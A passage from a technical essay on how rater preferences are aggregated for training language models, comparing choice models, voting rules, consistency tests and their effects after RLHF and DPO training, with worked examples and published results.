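With few raters per prompt, one of the models may be noisier than the other. A stricter comparison fits the models to separate groups of raters. Let p be the chance that the first model puts A above B when fitted to a random group, and q the same chance for the second model. Across two independent groups, two fits of the first model order the pair differently with probability 2p(1 − p), two fits of the second with probability 2q(1 − q), and one fit of each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The probability for one fit of each exceeds the average of the other two by exactly (p − q)². An excess near zero means that the models order the pair alike, apart from chance. For groups of 50 from the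 100-rater population, p is about 1% under Bradley-Terry and q is about 93% under the first-choice model, so the excess is 0.85 out of a possible 1.

### OpenAI's collective alignment data

The best public data for this test come from a survey described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, so the rankings influenced a written target instead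 of a reward model.

Participants also rated criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into scores. In the full version, each criterion that a response meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 4 on average contributes 4 × 2 = 8. One that a participant added and rated 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10, because nobody else saw it. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt and counts how many a response meets.

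To test the scores on 140 of the prompts, the researchers took the crowd's original top-ranked response and had a language model rewrite it in two ways. They then asked 982 people to rank the three versions, for up to 20 prompts each. For each prompt, they built a crowd ranking by sorting the responses by their average position. In the 100-rater example, the average positions are 1.75 for B, 2.09 for C and 2.16 for A. Sorting by average position is equivalent to using the Borda count, since with three responses the average position equals 3 − 2 × the Borda score.

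The full scores ordered 75% of pairs in the same way as the crowd ranking, and the core scores 76%. Both matched individual raters' choices only a little over 60% of the time. The gap arises because averaging removes much of the disagreement between raters. If a majority of size m forms on every pair, and the scores side with the majority on a share c of the pairs, they match an individual rater's choice with probability

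c × m + (1 − c) × (1 − m)

With c = 0.75 and m = 0.72, this is 61%. Scores that always sided with the majority would match only 72% of individual choices, and two randomly chosen raters would agree only about 60% of the time. The size of the true majority varies from pair to pair, but we would expect figures of 75% and 60% from scores that predict a divided crowd fairly well.

The 75% measures agreement with a crowd ranking built from average positions, so it might be higher or lower against one built from first choices. The rule also affected which responses people saw, because it determined which original response counted as the crowd's favourite. On the original four responses, the full scores agreed with the crowd on 61% of pairs and the core scores on 58%, although Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are hard to compare.

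One result compares two ways of aggregating the same ratings, the full and core scores. The two scores ordered about 10% of pairs differently (their Kendall distance), even though their accuracy was almost identical. Hitzig and colleagues write that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences and that they explored only a small part of the possible methods.

No one appears to have published a refit of these rankings with a Plackett-Luce, first-choice or mixture model. It is therefore unknown how often the crowd's preferred response depends on averaging positions, although anyone could find out from the released data.

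#### Two prompts refitted

A third-party version of the data, *coval world prefs*, lists the individual rankings for about 970 prompts. It uses the rankings in which participants judged what would be best for the world, and in each pair of responses it labels the one with the better average position "chosen". The table shows the results of fitting the models to two of these prompts, one about outside influences on the fall of the Berlin Wall and one about the safety of home births. Tied responses share their positions equally.

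| Prompt | Raters | Bradley-Terry | Plackett-Luce | First-choice | Pairs reversed by first-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Wall | 15 | A, C, D, B | A, C, D, B | A, D, C, B | 1 of 6 |
| Home birth | 13 | D, C, A, B | D, C, A, B | D, B, C, A | 2 of 6 |

The top response stays the same in both cases, and Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce agree completely. The first-choice model differs most on home births. Response B warns that official statistics may be biased and tells the user to be sceptical of mainstream sources. Seven of the 13 raters put it alone in last place, but two put it alone in first and another put it joint first. It therefore comes last by average position and second by first choices. The first-choice model would also switch the "chosen" label in the pair A and B from A to B.

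With 13 raters, chance could explain much of this. B leads C by only one first choice, and if the raters were resampled, C would tie or pass B about 40% of the time. A and B are also almost tied on average position, at 2.96 and 3.00. A single prompt with so few raters can't establish that the models disagree, so the top-change rate and Kendall distance need to be averaged over many prompts, and two are too few to estimate either.

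### Evidence from simulated juries

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) compared voting rules using simulated jurors. Each juror gives a positive or negative weight to each of six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority. Freedman set typical weights by hand for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and gave each century two camps. Juries of 30 then ranked possible answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

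Four rules picked the winners: plurality (most first choices), the Borda count, the Copeland rule and instant-runoff voting. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. In the 100-rater example, it eliminates B first, and B's 25 supporters move to C, which then beats A by 58 to 42. Plurality picks A in the same example, while Borda and Copeland pick B.

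For each question and type of jury, Freedman drew 200 random juries and recorded each rule's most frequent winner. When all jurors came from the same century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the rules agreed in one of three cases. In the other two, one answer won most often under plurality and instant-runoff, and another under Borda and Copeland.

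The rules sometimes agreed even when jurors disagreed. The rankings of 20th-century jurors were almost uncorrelated, with average correlations of 0.08 to 0.09, yet all four rules agreed on every question. The rankings of 21st-century jurors had average correlations of 0.40 to 0.50, but the rules disagreed on two of the three questions. Average correlation is therefore a poor substitute for running the rules, since one answer may win under all of them even in a deeply divided population.

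The choice of jurors mattered too. On gender equality, the answer that won most often under plurality in mixed juries won only 55% of the time, so two random mixed juries using plurality would pick different answers about half the time or more. Freedman regards the study as an illustration, too small to support general conclusions about when the voting rule matters.

### Leaderboards

The chatbot comparison site LMArena ranks AI systems with a Bradley-Terry model, which Gölz and colleagues describe as effectively a ranking by Borda score. That description would normally not hold, because the site pairs some systems more often than others. But when LMArena fits the model, it divides each comparison's weight by how often it selects that pair, so with enough votes every pair counts equally.

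Leaderboard users can try several of the top systems, so the list doesn't need to settle on one compromise. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise data can't always determine whether the top few systems include one that each user likes. In one population, 60% of users rank six systems a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, ten equally large groups have different rankings that produce the same pairwise results, so Bradley-Terry gives the order a, b, c, d, e, f for both populations. The top three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but 40% of users in the first find only their three least preferred systems there.

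Their alternative standard is local stability. A list of the top k systems is locally stable if, for each excluded system, at most 1/k of users prefer it to everything on the list. In the first population, the list of a, b and c is not locally stable, because 40% of users prefer f to all three and the limit for a list of three is one third.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested this with a simulation based on LMArena votes for 20 leading systems. They fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories and generated users whose rankings varied around these. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the top-four and top-five lists from the overall Bradley-Terry ranking were unstable. With moderate variation, the top-five list was unstable. With wide variation, all the lists were stable because no large group of users shared the same objection.

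Their method builds the list by repeatedly adding systems for users whom the existing choices serve poorly. It produced stable lists at every length and level of variation, but the proven guarantee is much weaker. For a single list of k systems, it allows slightly more than 16/k of users to prefer an excluded system, which rules out nothing for lists of 16 or fewer. The method also has to choose each user's comparisons as it goes, so the researchers could not run it on existing votes.

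### Which raters count

Changing the aggregation model may have a small effect compared with changing who is in the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the least consistent raters from existing data and recalculated the results. The majority's judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

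This figure measures something different from a top-change rate between models. Removing any group of raters would flip some close majorities, so the right baseline is the effect of removing the same number of raters at random. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency was directionally biased, so these raters did more than add random noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often give unrelated answers, because they have no settled view. But consistency is an imperfect test. If one rater always reads "helpful" as informative and another always reads it as emotionally supportive, both will pass. A rater torn between two legitimate considerations may fail. Ghafouri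 and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some inconsistent answers at a lower weight. A developer can show how much this decision affects the results by running the model comparison with and without the consistency filter.

### Choosing by prediction

A natural way to choose a model is to fit each candidate to part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest. The usual measure is log loss, the average of −log(the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice), where lower is better. The result depends on what the models have to predict. The table gives the losses for a large new sample with the same proportions as the 100-rater example.

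| Model | Predicting favourites out of three | Predicting choices between two |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| Bradley-Terry | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Plackett-Luce | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.10 | 0.69 |

The first-choice model predicts favourites best, but it predicts pairs less accurately than guessing would. The other two models predict favourites worse than guessing would. A developer will train towards B if they select the model by its accuracy on pairs, or towards A if they select it by its accuracy on favourites.

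The choice of held-out data also matters. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model must generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people. Holding out random comparisons doesn't properly test generalisation to any of the three if the same people, prompts and responses also appear in the training data.

Prediction is a sensible criterion when there is an independent answer to predict. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compared several ways of combining the rankings that language models gave one another's answers. It adopted the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the order with the smallest total Kendall distance to the individual rankings, because this rule's results matched human rankings best. When the rankings to be combined are human, there is no such independent answer.

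Better prediction does not show that a target is fairer, because a model can predict a disagreement perfectly and still leave open how to resolve it. The mixture model reproduces the 100 raters' rankings exactly, yet A, B and C all remain defensible targets. Predictive accuracy also cannot show which response has the highest average utility, because choices do not fully reveal how strongly people feel. Accuracy is an average over recorded choices, so people who contribute more comparisons have more influence on which model scores best, and a model can score well overall while predicting a small group badly.

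### Choosing by consistency

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does not assume a true ranking, so it suits questions on which people legitimately disagree. The algorithm randomly splits the raters into two groups, applies each candidate rule to both groups, and measures the Kendall distance between the two resulting rankings. It repeats this over many splits and chooses the rule with the lowest average distance.

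A rule that always returned alphabetical order would be perfectly consistent, so the researchers consider only rules that treat all options alike and all raters alike. They count a tie as half a reversal so that a rule can't score best by declaring everything tied.

In one of their examples, equal numbers of voters hold the rankings a > b > c, a > c > b, and b > c > a. Plurality averages at most 1.31 reversals out of three. Veto, which ranks options by how rarely they come last, averages at least 1.5, because every option comes last equally often, so any difference between the groups is due to chance. The algorithm therefore ranks plurality above veto.

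On the 100-rater example, it selects veto, because the two groups disagree on about 4% of pairs under veto, compared with 21% under plurality and 23% under Borda. Disagreement under veto is low because B is never ranked last and A is ranked last clearly more often than C. But veto ignores every first choice, and nothing in the raters' preferences suggests that first choices are irrelevant.

The comparison also depends on how disagreement is measured. Plurality does slightly better than Borda here only because Borda nearly ties A and C for the lower places. If the developer counts only changes in the top response, the groups disagree in fewer than 1% of splits under Borda and roughly a third under plurality. A developer who cares mainly about the top response should use that measure, which the algorithm also allows.

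Berker and colleagues applied the method to several kinds of data:

- **Simulated rankings.** When a Plackett-Luce model generated the rankings, fitting that model was the most consistent rule and also came closest to the true order. The equivalent held for rankings from the Mallows model, which the Kemeny-Young rule fits best.
- **Telescope proposals.** In two rounds of applications to a large radio telescope, with more than 1,600 proposals in each, Plackett-Luce and Borda were about equally consistent. Removing each proposal's best and worst rank before calculating Borda scores made the results less consistent.
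- **City elections.** In 21 of 25 US elections, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both groups in every split tested, but it was not always the same rule. Instant-runoff voting, which the cities used, was sometimes the least consistent.
- **Formula One.** Changes to the championship's points system in 2003 and 2010 both made season rankings more consistent.

Most of these averages come from only ten random splits, so small differences between rules mean little.

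When the data determine the rule, a response can do worse after some raters move it up their rankings, because the algorithm may switch to another rule. Berker and colleagues prove that this must sometimes happen with any method that treats raters alike and meets a basic symmetry condition, even if extra support helps a response under each candidate rule on its own. Their experiments suggest that such cases are rare. Consistency also has the same limit as prediction, because a consistent rule can ignore a minority in both groups.

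### Choosing by stated principles

The remaining approach is to decide what the target should achieve and choose a rule that achieves it. Freedman used instant-runoff voting as the main rule because near-duplicate answers, which language models often produce, do not change its result. In the 100-rater example, this rule picks C although B beats C by 67 to 33. A developer who insists on the majority winner would have to reject instant-runoff voting despite its advantage with duplicates. The principles behind the welfare rules in the previous section conflict in similar ways.

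A developer can also express a principle as a metric and report it for each rule. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) scores each method by its average alignment with demographic groups, its alignment with the worst-served group, and a fairness index that measures how equal alignment is across groups. On ranking tasks, rewards based on Borda scores reached an average alignment of 0.61 and a fairness index of up to 0.95. A baseline trained on averaged preferences had average alignment of 0.31 to 0.50 and a fairness index of 0.83 to 0.89. The fairness index needs to be reported with the other two scores because a system that serves all groups equally badly would also score high on it.

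Berker and colleagues prove that if every candidate rule respects unanimity, or always selects a majority winner when there is one, then so does any procedure for choosing among them. A developer can therefore use principles to narrow the list of rules and consistency to choose from those that remain. For the 100 raters, every rule that always selects a majority winner picks B, so requiring this property settles the top response before any test of consistency.

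Berker and colleagues cite studies showing that voters often favour whichever rule helps their preferred candidate. A developer who compares the winning responses before choosing a principle can likewise choose the one that favours the responses they prefer. Publishing the rule before fitting any model makes this harder.

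## Carrying the difference through to the trained model

Users see a trained policy's responses, not a reward model's scores. Training can turn a small difference between two targets into a large one, or hide it almost completely. The effect depends on the tilt strength β, the scale of the rewards and how likely the policy was to give each response before training.

### Where the policy formula comes from

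RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the responses the new policy gives. It is zero if training does not change the policy.

Suppose training moves a tiny amount of probability from response z to response y. The average reward then changes in proportion to r(y) − r(z), and the drift changes in proportion to

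log(new probability of y / starting probability of y) − log(new probability of z / starting probability of z)

At the best policy, no such move helps, so the reward gap must equal the second expression divided by β. Multiplying both sides by β and taking exponentials gives:

new odds of y against z = starting odds × exp(β × (r(y) − r(z)))

This holds for every pair, so each response's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × reward). The derivation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each prompt freely. A real language model shares its parameters across prompts and only approximates this solution.

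Halpern and colleagues warn that later training can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model, because the reward gap is in the exponent. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.05, training moves their probabilities to 56% and 44% when β = 5, but to 92% and 8% when β = 50.

### The 100-rater example after training

The table applies the formula to the three sets of scores fitted to the 100-rater example. All three responses start with equal probability.

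| Model | β = 1: A | B | C | β = 5: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 26% | 45% | 29% | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| Plackett-Luce | 21% | 50% | 29% | 1% | 93% | 6% |
| First-choice | 42% | 25% | 33% | 73% | 5% | 22% |

At β = 1, all three policies give every response fairly often. The first-choice policy gives each one exactly as often as raters rank it first. At β = 5, the Bradley-Terry policy nearly always answers B and the first-choice policy usually answers A. The difference in how often these two policies give B grows from 20 percentage points to 81.

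If users share the raters' tastes, the first-choice policy at β = 5 gives them their favourite response 39% of the time, compared with 27% for the Bradley-Terry policy. But it also gives them their last choice 51% of the time, compared with 7%.

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both put B first, so strong enough training produces nearly the same policy from either. The gap between the two policies' probabilities of answering B grows from five percentage points at β = 1 to about ten at β = 3, then falls to less than one at β = 10, when both almost always answer B.

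The starting distribution can bring that difference back. Suppose the untrained policy answers A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. With β = 5, the Bradley-Terry policy still answers A half the time and B 45% of the time, although its reward model ranks A last. The Plackett-Luce policy answers B 76% of the time. Both reward models rank the responses in the same order, but the gap between B and A is larger in the Plackett-Luce fit, so training shifts more probability from A to B.

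#### Rescaled rewards

Only the product of β and the reward appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A developer who changes the aggregation model and keeps β fixed may therefore change the strength of training by accident. In this example, replacing the logistic curve with the normal curve multiplies the rewards by about 0.62. At β = 5, this lowers B's probability from 86% to 71%, although the raters and the order of the responses are the same. Raising β to about 8 restores the original probability.

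A fairer comparison adjusts β for each model until all the policies have drifted equally far. The Bradley-Terry policy at β = 5 has a drift of 0.61. Plackett-Luce reaches this drift at β = 3.7 and, like Bradley-Terry, gives B 86%, so the earlier difference between them was almost entirely one of scale. The first-choice model reaches it at β = 7.4 and gives A 84%, which makes its difference from Bradley-Terry slightly larger than before.

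### Replacing Bradley-Terry with a classifier

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argued that developers do not need the Bradley-Terry model. Its alternative splits each comparison into two separate examples, a response that won and a response that lost. An ordinary classifier learns to predict whether a response wins, and its log-odds serve as the reward.

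If the classifier can fit each response's score independently, it predicts that response's share of wins. In the 100-rater example, these shares are the Borda scores of 42%, 62.5% and 45.5%, which give rewards of −0.32 for A, +0.51 for B and −0.18 for C. The order is the same as under Bradley-Terry and every gap is about 1.5 times as large, so switching to the classifier has the same effect here as raising β from 5 to 7.5. The two methods can rank responses differently when some responses face stronger opponents than others, because the classifier doesn't adjust for opponent strength.

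Sun and colleagues reason that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. This is true for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. In the 100-rater example with equal starting probabilities, best-of-5 returns B 87% of the time under both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce, and A 87% of the time under the first-choice model. But the result of training with a drift penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards.

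The researchers compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning. The prompts came from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH. They labeled the responses with an existing reward model, adding random errors that were more common when two responses had similar scores. They then trained small reward models on up to 40,000 of these labels, used each one to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the picks with the original reward model.

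The classifiers generally chose better responses than Bradley-Terry did, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. When the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality, comparing them with each other often produced a reward model that didn't help choose responses. Comparing responses to different prompts worked much better.

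These results show how efficiently each method recovers one known reward from noisy labels. All the labels came from the same reward, so there was no disagreement to resolve. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, both methods should find the same best response.

### Replacing Bradley-Terry in direct training

Tang and Feng make a similar substitution inside DPO. Their framework, ranked choice preference optimization, keeps DPO's link between rewards and policy probabilities but allows other choice models. They tested the first-choice model, Plackett-Luce for a rater's top two responses, and a Mallows-type model.

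A Mallows-type model assumes one central ranking, with raters' answers scattered around it. In Tang and Feng's version, the probability of choosing a response is multiplied by a constant φ for each available response ranked above it. With three responses and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. With two, raters choose the higher-ranked one 67% of the time, however much better it is, because the model uses only the order of the responses.

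When raters disagree, this Mallows-type model can change the target. For each rater's full ranking of three responses, it adds two penalty points if the central ranking reverses the rater's first and second choices, and one point if it reverses the second and third. The best-fitting central ranking has the lowest total. In the 100-rater example, the totals are 124 for A, B, C, 125 for C, A, B and 150 for B, C, A. The model therefore puts A first by one point, whereas Plackett-Luce puts B first when fitted to the same rankings. If the developer splits the rankings into pairs, the Mallows-type model's best fit goes back to B, C, A.

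Tang and Feng's experiments could not reveal such a reversal. They generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and had a single reward model rank them, so each prompt had one ranking. DPO and the pairwise Mallows-type method used only the best and worst of the five. The training version of the Mallows-type model gives more weight to prompts with higher predicted agreement among raters, but it estimates this agreement from the language model's uncertainty.

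They evaluated the trained models on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares the trained model's answers to 805 questions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard does the same for 500 technical prompts, but compares against an older version of GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that Llama-3-8B-Instruct won after each kind of training. The length-controlled column corrects for the judging model's tendency to favour longer answers.

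| Choice model | Training data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | Best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Mallows-type | Best and worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| First-choice | Best of five | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
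| Mallows-type | Best of five | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Plackett-Luce | Top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-type | Top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

On the raw AlpacaEval score, the Mallows-type model trained on the top two beats DPO by 12.8 points. Correcting for length cuts this lead to 0.7 points, which suggests that most of it came from longer answers. On Arena-Hard, the Mallows-type model leads by 4.6 points with one judge and has no lead with the other. Comparisons between models trained on the same kind of data have fewer confounds, and in those the Mallows-type model usually scores slightly higher.

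The results for Gemma-2-9B-it are similar. The Mallows-type model beats DPO by 3.7 points on raw AlpacaEval but trails by 2.4 after the length correction. On Arena-Hard it leads by one to two points, within the margin of error. For Llama, the six trained versions in the table have length-controlled scores within three points of one another, all at least 14 points above the untrained model's.

### MixDPO after training

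The MixDPO experiments used human preferences, but the preference model lets raters differ only in choice sharpness, not in how they rank responses. Imai and colleagues trained on roughly 55,000 comparisons from each dataset and tested the trained models on 425 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model won.

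| Dataset and base model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The main result is the gamma version's 11.2-point gain over DPO on PRISM with Pythia. In a second set of results, in the paper's appendix, DPO scores 58.7% on the same combination and the gamma version scores 64.0%, a gain about half as large. On HH with Pythia, the lognormal version is 2.4 points ahead of DPO in the main results but 4.3 points behind in the appendix. DPO's own score differs by up to ten points between the two sets, so a single difference of a few points is weak evidence for either method.

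The appendix also includes a control in which η varies randomly but training does not adjust its distribution. On PRISM with Pythia, this version of the lognormal model won 63.5% of comparisons, against 61.0% for the version that learned the distribution at the main learning rate. Much of the lognormal model's advantage there may therefore come from the altered training objective, not from learning how much raters differ. For the gamma model, however, learning the distribution raised the win rate from 49.7% to 64.0%.

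Imai and colleagues also used a measure closer to the raters' preferences: how much more probability the trained policy gave the preferred response than the rejected one, on a log scale, in held-out human comparisons. With Pythia on PRISM, both versions of MixDPO improved this margin over DPO on average, with gains across age, gender, education and employment groups. But a policy can increase its margins by making its probabilities more extreme, without ordering any more pairs correctly. The share of pairs the policy orders correctly in each group would be easier to interpret.

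### Raters, disagreement, scales and training methods

The choice of formula is one of several decisions that affect a trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied several others in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

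By the paper's estimates, men found the same responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the results and pooled the effects across the seven models.

| Decision | Comparison | Quality scored | Difference in effect |
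|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | DPO against GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Training method | DPO against GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |
| Disagreement | All ratings against majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Rating scale | Five points against two | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Raters | Women against men | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Raters | Liberals against conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
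| Raters | White against Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |

In each row, the first option produced lower toxicity or higher emotional awareness. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. The comparison between the methods used models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, while the toxicity results for disagreement and rating scales come from models trained on toxicity alone.

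In these experiments, the training method and the treatment of disagreement affected toxicity more than the choice between male and female raters did. The demographic effects were still measurable, and they are consistent with stricter raters producing models that do better on the quality being rated. Women rated responses as more toxic than men did, and the models trained on their ratings became less toxic. Liberal and White participants gave lower ratings for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings scored higher on it.

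The disagreement experiment comes closest to testing a change of aggregation rule. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings for each response by 0.229, taking the majority rating by 0.158, and using only the first rater by 0.146. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The amount of data could also explain some of the advantage of keeping every rating, since doing so leaves about three times as many examples as keeping one per response. However, averaging also leaves only one rating per response, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. Unlike a majority vote, an average retains how far opinions differ, which seems to help.

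A lower toxicity score does not show that a model serves its raters better. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard of toxicity, although the survey had found that men and women apply different ones. Expert reviewers agreed with its scores 85% of the time, which is evidence that the scores measure that standard but does not show whose standard it is.

### Why win rates can mislead

A win rate depends on who judges the answers. Suppose a benchmark compares the first-choice and Bradley-Terry policies from the 100-rater example at β = 5, and the judge is a language model with the same preferences as the 42 raters who rank A, B, C. The first-choice policy would win 75% of the comparisons. If the 100 raters judged the same answers, the Bradley-Terry policy would win 59%. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would make the benchmark's result more precise but no more representative of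 the 100 raters.

Imai and colleagues acknowledge that a language model judge may introduce biases and call for human evaluation. But human judges may also introduce biases if they come from outside the target population or only from its largest group.

When simulated raters all share one reward, an experiment can show which aggregation model learns fastest or is least affected by mistakes, but not whether the models resolve disagreements differently.

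Tang and Feng's study has both problems, since one reward model ranked the training responses and other language models judged the results. Sun and colleagues scored responses with the same reward that produced their labels, which is a fair test of whether training recovers that reward. Imai and colleagues trained models on real disagreement, as did Ali and colleagues, but both groups used language models to score the generated answers.

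### Designs that avoid both problems

One solution is to simulate groups with different rewards and score the trained policy against the utilities of the whole population. Shirali and colleagues partly did this with raters who preferred texts of different lengths, but they measured how well the policy ordered pairs of responses, not the utility of the responses it generated. In such a simulation, the researcher knows everyone's utilities and can calculate the average utility, the utility of the worst-off group and how often each group receives its favourite response. How well the results apply to real groups depends on how closely the simulated groups resemble them.

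In the other solution, several identified raters rank the responses to each prompt, and the developer fits every aggregation model to the same rankings. The developer then uses each fit to train a policy from the same starting model, adjusting β so that the policies drift equally far from it. New people from the same population then judge the policies' answers without knowing which policy produced them. With one judgment each from 400 people, the margin of error on a win rate is about five points, which is small enough to detect the 59% result in the 100-rater example.

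*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how to collect more informative judgments for such a study. Its twenty Malaysian participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and explained why, with three people judging each prompt. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A forced choice between the two would hide that a rater accepts both.

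On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority of raters accepted at least two responses. Raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted every response with that probability, regardless of its content, a majority would still have accepted at least two responses on about 80% of prompts. The claim that rejected alternatives reflect coherent points of view is therefore better supported by the written explanations than by this count. Chua and colleagues did not train a policy, but researchers could ask new participants the same questions about a trained policy's answers.

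Even with the right judges, a head-to-head win rate favours policies that please majorities. The first-choice policy in the 100-rater example loses by that measure but gives more people their favourite answer. Researchers should therefore choose their measures before training, include how often people receive an answer they find unacceptable, and report the results for each group. They should also train each policy several times with different random seeds, to distinguish effects of the aggregation model from chance differences between training runs.
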